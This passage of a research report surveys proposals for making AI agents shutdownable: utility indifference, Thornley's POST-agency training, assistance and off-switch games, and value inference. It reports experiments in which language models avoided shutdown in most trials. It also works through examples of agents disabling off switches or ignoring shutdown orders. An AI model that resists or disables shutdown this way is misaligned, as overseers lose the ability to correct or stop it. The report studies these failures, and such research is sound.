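The edits can still have different effects on the agent's successors. If an agent copies its goal into a new system and lets that system learn the facts from data, the new system won't have the false belief, because it will learn that people sometimes press buttons. The compensation is part of the goal, so it gets copied too. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent neither gains nor loses by deleting this sort of compensation, so it may not keep it. They suggest very slightly reducing the deduction for the agent's later goal, to give the agent a small reason to leave the compensation in place.

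*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can keep an agent under control if several conditions hold. Mainly, making the agent indifferent must also ensure that people stay vigilant and can still shut down both the agent and anything it has built. Caution must also not lower the agent's utility. The proof therefore assumes much of what a designer would want the method to provide.

### Ignoring the chances of shutdown

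Elliott Thornley has proposed a different change to the agent's values. In 2024, Thornley proved that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press of its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Thornley therefore proposes removing such preferences.

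In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both last equally long before shutdown. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely shutdown is at each time.

In one test of the idea, a language model has to summarise a legal case. It can either leave its chance of shutdown unchanged or spend time on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely, which somewhat reduces the quality of its work.

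| | Score if shutdown comes after 60,000 steps | Score if shutdown comes after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 3 (65% chance) | 9 (35% chance) | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 1 (25% chance) | 7 (75% chance) | 5.50 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would write the script, but Thornley's agent wouldn't, because the script lowers its score no matter when shutdown comes. It behaves as if the script couldn't affect the time of shutdown, even if it knows that it can. A compensated agent acts as if there will be no shutdown, while Thornley's agent still takes into account how good its work will be if shutdown comes early.

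This agent violates Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. It chooses at random between an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a later one with a score of 9, and it would still do so if the lower score rose to 4. An agent that was indifferent between the original options would then choose the early shutdown.

Researchers train such agents by putting them through the same situation repeatedly. The agent's reward depends on its score relative to the best score possible for the shutdown time it chose, and the reward shrinks the more often the agent has already chosen that time. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) found that this worked for simple agents moving around a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to agents with deep neural networks and to language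 models.

Some of the first results for language models turned out to depend on the order in which the options appeared. In October 2026 an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported new experiments on four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. On a measure where 1 means choosing evenly between two shutdown times, models trained with the paper's method scored from 0.65 to 0.88, while models trained on ordinary rewards scored below 0.06. The models trained with the paper's method also chose almost the best available work for whichever time they picked.

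The researchers then gave the models choices like the one about the script, none of which had been part of their training. The models gave something up to influence shutdown in a smaller share of their answers than models trained on ordinary rewards did. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points, or 17 to 27 points when the models had little to gain. This is encouraging, but the models were choosing between written descriptions of shutdown, and the effect was smaller when they had more to gain.

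Thorstad objects that the method makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 101 in a longer one, and can choose to make the game longer. An ordinary agent collects 101 coins, while an agent trained to choose evenly between the two lengths averages 51. Thorstad compares this agent to a person who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely.

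Thornley's proposal is meant to make an agent ignore its effects on when it is shut down, so the question is in which situations it should ignore them. In Thorstad's example, lengthening the game is harmless and useful. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each game length because an agent that always chose the longer game would have the kind of preference that might lead it to resist shutdown. They hope that companies can train agents this way without making them worse at tasks where the agents can't affect when they are shut down. The proposal also doesn't require the agent to repair a broken shutdown button or to build only successors that obey one, both of which Soares and colleagues wanted.

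Thorstad also questions whether the evidence of resistance justifies these drawbacks. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced these rates to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting completely when told that the way to shut themselves down was to ask for the next problem. Explaining the reason for the shutdown had the same effect. So some of the apparent resistance may have come from a mistaken belief about what the user wanted, which a designer could correct without changing the model's values.

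## Can an AI hold its goal as a belief about what people want?

A model that has misunderstood its user will change course when somebody corrects it only if it is trying to do what the user wants. In an assistance game, that is the AI's only goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game for one human and one robot. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot could use it to learn that somebody wants coffee in the morning, but the robot should not start wanting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot instead receives the same reward as the human.

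This reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. The robot therefore scores each act a by

Σ P(θ | what the robot has seen) U(a,θ)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ, and U(a,θ) is how good the act would be for a human with those wants. U never changes. When the robot learns more about θ, it prefers different acts without any adjustment to its values, so its working goal reduces to a belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as possible even if the robot's choices depend only on the current state of the world and its belief about θ.

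In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so a human working alone would make two paperclips. If the human did so here, a robot that started with no idea of θ would learn only that it was above 0.5 and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by teaching the robot than by making the preferred items. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of teaching in the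 solutions to larger games.

Uncertainty about θ makes a difference only if the robot can learn more about θ. If it can't, it might as well average the possible reward functions and treat the result as its goal.

### Why the robot would leave its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies this idea to shutdown. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off is worth 0.

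Suppose the act is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because the human stops the robot only when the act would be bad. As the robot becomes more certain that the act is good, it gains less by waiting:

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the human | Gain from waiting |
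|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any belief the robot might have, the gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit of the good cases, here 0.6, and the expected harm of the bad ones, here 0.4. So if the human is rational, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the act could be good and could be bad.

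This robot gains from a working button because it can learn from the human's decision, whereas an agent with utility indifference gains nothing from one. If lightning, rather than the human, switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.1 and the robot would do better to act.

People make mistakes, however. Let p be the probability that the act is good, and suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e, and acting at once is worth 2p − 1. If the robot thinks the act is probably good, it will wait only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure the act is good will therefore defer to somebody who is wrong 30% of the time, but one that is 99% sure won't defer to somebody who is wrong 2% of the time.

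This is sometimes the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is 99% sure can also be mistaken. Making robots as uncertain as possible doesn't fix this, because a robot less sure than its evidence warrants will be less useful, especially when it has many acts to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates the human's utilities from a signal, and proves that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

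*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of human error is enough for a robot to act without asking. The robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right, but 40.5 − 41ε if it is misleading with probability ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. The real chance could easily be higher, since Rob might mishear Alice or she might be fooling herself about what she likes.

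Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice. At an error rate of 2%, it would lose nothing by hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can therefore want to learn what people think without deferring to them.

Neth adds that some agents may refuse even free information. An agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly never expects free information to make it do worse. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst cases may refuse information because it could be misleading. An agent that thinks it might update incorrectly should also refuse information in some situations. Real machines might well update incorrectly, because exact updating can take far too much computation.

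### When the AI has learned all it can

A further objection comes from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes MIRI's dispute with CHAI, the Berkeley centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to develop assistance games. MIRI argues that an AI will eventually have learned everything it can about what people want, and that any remaining uncertainty then averages out to a single utility function, which the AI has the usual reasons to protect. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. It can also arise earlier, because an AI that expects to finish learning may resist shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns.

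The off-switch game leaves this out because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the act. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, study the human and then judge the act itself, with a 5% chance of error. In the first example, this would be worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. Deferring to a human with a 10% chance of error would be worth 0.5, so the robot would disable the switch.

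Defenders of assistance games can reply that the human is better off as a result if the robot's prior includes what the human really wants and the robot reasons well, since shutting it down would then be a mistake by the human's own standards. However, people want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot's prior or reasoning is wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. It might defer to people about the colour, but nothing they said could convince it that they didn't want the paperclips.

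I think the reply shows that the difficulty lies in the prior, but that doesn't make the proposal work as a safeguard. An AI's uncertainty can make it defer to people while it can still learn more from them than it could in other ways, but that uncertainty can't protect them if the AI's prior leaves out what they want.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives an example of a similar failure. An act is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign in the robot's version of this formula to a plus. The faulty robot thinks the act is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers the act whatever θ is. Because it treats the human's orders only as evidence about θ, it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the act is worth −50 to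 the human. These cases lower the human's average outcome by 2.5, and the other 95% raise it by at most 1.9, because none of them is worth more than 2. The average is therefore negative.

If the designer makes the robot obey shutdown orders automatically, the human can order the safe alternative and shut down any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where people can shut it down if it can. The paper recommends looking for designs whose safety depends on one small piece of verified code rather than on an entire prior.

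### What the designer still has to decide

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that assistance games replace the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. The designer also has to decide whose wants count. A household assistant might know exactly how much a teenager wants to play the drums at midnight and how much the parents want to sleep, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much weight to give each of them.

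The designer must also decide what counts as evidence of a want. When somebody presses the off switch, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | press) ∝ P(press | θ) P(θ)

The first factor on the right is a theory of how people with different wants behave. A robot that assumes presses are deliberate will take this press as strong evidence against what it was doing, while a robot that assumes they are mostly accidents will learn little. Either robot could estimate how often accidents happen by watching more presses, but only if it already had some way to tell accidental presses from deliberate ones.

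A designer who builds desires out of beliefs, within the limits of Lewis's theorem, still has to choose which worlds are good. In an assistance game, the designer can leave much more for the AI to find out, but has to supply the rule that connects what people do to what is good for them.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Suppose someone walks across town to a restaurant that closed last week. They may have wanted dinner and believed it was open, or they may have known it was closed and wanted the walk. A helpful robot should tell them about the closure in the first case but needn't in the second. If the robot assumed that people always act rationally on true beliefs, it would conclude that they wanted to go to a closed restaurant.

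Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, forgetfulness and every other source of error. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation would know only the result of applying p to R, and many different pairs of p and R give the same result.

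The smallest example is a person who takes tea when offered tea or coffee:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Takes the best option | Tea |
| Coffee | Takes the worst option | Coffee |
| Neither more than the other | Takes tea regardless of reward | Either |

All three descriptions predict the same choice. We can describe any behaviour, however complicated, in similar ways. We can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, or reverse the signs and assume that the person always chooses the worst option, or assume that the person has no preferences and just behaves that way. Any reward function will fit the behaviour if we choose the planner to match. This is worse than the problem of state-dependent utility, where an observer could at least assume that the agent was choosing well by its own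 standards.

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward function that fit the person must together produce the person's behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three descriptions in the table needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, so all three are among the simplest possible.

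We can't use simplicity to determine even whether we have inferred someone's values or the opposite of them. If we reverse the sign of both the true planner and the true reward function, the resulting pair is about as simple and predicts exactly the same behaviour, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they really want.

These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a description we would find reasonable is more complicated than the three in the table. It would have to specify each of the person's biases exactly. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number before naming a price can influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The description would have to include the size of both effects and count them as errors.

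Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. If the person groans on finding the restaurant closed, most of us would infer that they had hoped to eat there. But the groan is also behaviour, and we can infer disappointment from it only if we assume that people groan when they are disappointed.

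Later research has examined how much an observer needs to assume. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers people who sometimes make mistakes but take the best available act more often than any other. If the observer knows this but is wrong about how often they make mistakes, any reward function the observer fits to their behaviour will still rank the right acts highest, because those are the acts people take most often.

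The sizes of the rewards can still be wrong. Suppose somebody chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time and follows the exponential policy from the discussion of control as inference. At a temperature of 1, tea must be worth 1 more than coffee to them, and at a temperature of 2 it must be worth 2 more. If bringing tea instead of coffee had a drawback of 1.5 for the person, an assistant would bring tea under the second estimate but not under the first.

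The assumption also excludes many ordinary errors. "Best" means best in the actual environment, so people who keep choosing badly because of a false belief don't satisfy the assumption. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) brings these results together in a single framework and notes that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications. It cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved.

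*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether a single reward function exists. It argues that people's sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no utility function could capture the overall value of an outcome. Complexity and sensitivity to context don't establish this, since a utility function can be arbitrarily complex and can take context into account. But if the mechanisms conflicted so that people had no consistent ranking of outcomes, an assistance game whose prior contained only utility functions would have no correct answer.

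### Correcting people's beliefs but not their values

Some proposals would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, which requires it to separate people's beliefs from their values. The best known is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). The AI would work out what an idealised humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones, but it would treat their values with much more respect.

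The two walkers from the beginning of this report show why the separation matters. They always made the same choices, but correcting their beliefs can separate them. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.45, and the AI gives both of them this figure without changing their utilities:

| | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 5 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | Leave it at home |
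| Second walker | 0.45 × 6 + 0.55 × 4 = 4.9 | 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 | Bring it |

An AI that knew only their earlier choices would have to guess which walker it was helping.

Wei Dai feared that the division between beliefs and values might be arbitrary, which would count against Yudkowsky's proposal. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* accepted this conclusion. They expected an AI built on the proposal to need enough popular support to avoid being shut down, so it would have to appeal to people as they are, including the biases that blur the distinction.

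Looking at how people reason, instead of only at their choices, may not avoid the problem, because people may not keep their beliefs and values apart. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, a LessWrong post, argues that the two are entangled and that we separate them only with effort, one question at a time. Its main example is someone who rejects evidence from political opponents because it threatens their own values. Another is an inventor whose fondness for an idea makes it harder to accept a colleague's doubts about whether anyone would use it.

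These examples are suggestive, but a person with separate beliefs and values could behave the same way. As a commenter on the post pointed out, it can be dangerous to accept information from people whose interests conflict with your own. Someone who distrusts their opponents has good reason to discount what those opponents say. To test whether values were distorting this person's beliefs, we could give them the same evidence from a source they trusted. If they still resisted it, but readily accepted equally strong evidence that didn't threaten their values, distrust would no longer explain the difference.

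Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments that raise more direct difficulties. In one, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The digits had nothing to do with the goods, so it seems odd to say that they changed what people valued. In another, the order of the questions affected how people described their values. People asked about the Allais lotteries disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that asked people which of their choices were mistakes could therefore get different answers depending on when and how it asked.

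The experiments suggest that there isn't always a definite set of values that an AI could leave unchanged while correcting everything else. They don't show that people have no beliefs or values. Many cases are clear, and almost anyone who wanted dinner at a restaurant would want to be told that it had closed.

### Values that depend on a picture of the world

Even a value that is clearly separate from beliefs has to be about something, and people describe what they want in terms of how they think the world works. An AI's better model of the world may not contain the things they care about. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines this problem for an agent that replaces its own model. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model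 may not contain atoms as separate objects, so it has to work out what its goal now means.

A designer who wants a warm room could define the agent's goal by its sensor readings, which remain available in any model. But an agent that cares only about the reading might tamper with the thermometer instead of warming the room.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one and applying the original utilities. His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the places in between look the same. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searches for translations between the two models, in both directions, that let each model predict as closely as possible how the other behaves and what the agent will see.

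In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end. The middle place had no exact counterpart, so the program treated it as an about equal mix of the old second and third places. If the agent's original goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, it would now assign full utility to that place and about half as much to the middle.

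That compromise seems sensible, but the discovery of a fifth place didn't require it. Somebody who wanted to stand exactly one step from the left-hand end would give the middle place no value. The forager that discovered poisonous sweet berries had the same problem when it had to divide its preference for "sweet" between two new categories. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

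The problem also arises between a person and an AI. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that what people value depends on latent variables, meaning things in their picture of the world that they don't observe directly. Suppose an AI shows somebody pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. The person may rank the worlds equally, although they would prefer the one without the genocide if they knew about it. As *The pointers problem distilled* puts it, an AI that relied on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of their values. It would have no reason to prevent suffering that nobody could see.

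The AI should therefore use its own knowledge of what is happening and the person's view of what matters. To do that, it has to find what the person means by "suffering" in its own model, which might describe the world in completely different terms. The model may also contain nothing that matches the person's concept. Suppose a man wants his grandmother's ghost to be at peace, and the AI knows that there are no ghosts. It could decide that the wish no longer applies, or that he really wants to honour her memory. Correcting his belief doesn't determine which of these interpretations would respect his values.

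Assistance games usually assume that the human knows θ. Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that people have to learn their own values too, and that they use feelings of reward as evidence. For example, someone who has always wanted to play the cello might find that they dread every lesson and conclude that they never valued playing as much as they thought. But someone who feels wonderful after taking a drug needn't conclude that the drug is valuable, if they know it would produce that feeling whether or not it was.

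On this view, people's wants can change with evidence, much as the robot's working goal does. A good assistant would sometimes help people find out what they value instead of acting on their first answer. But it would still need to know what their feelings were evidence of. For example, one cello student may dread lessons because they don't care about playing, and another because they care so much about playing well.
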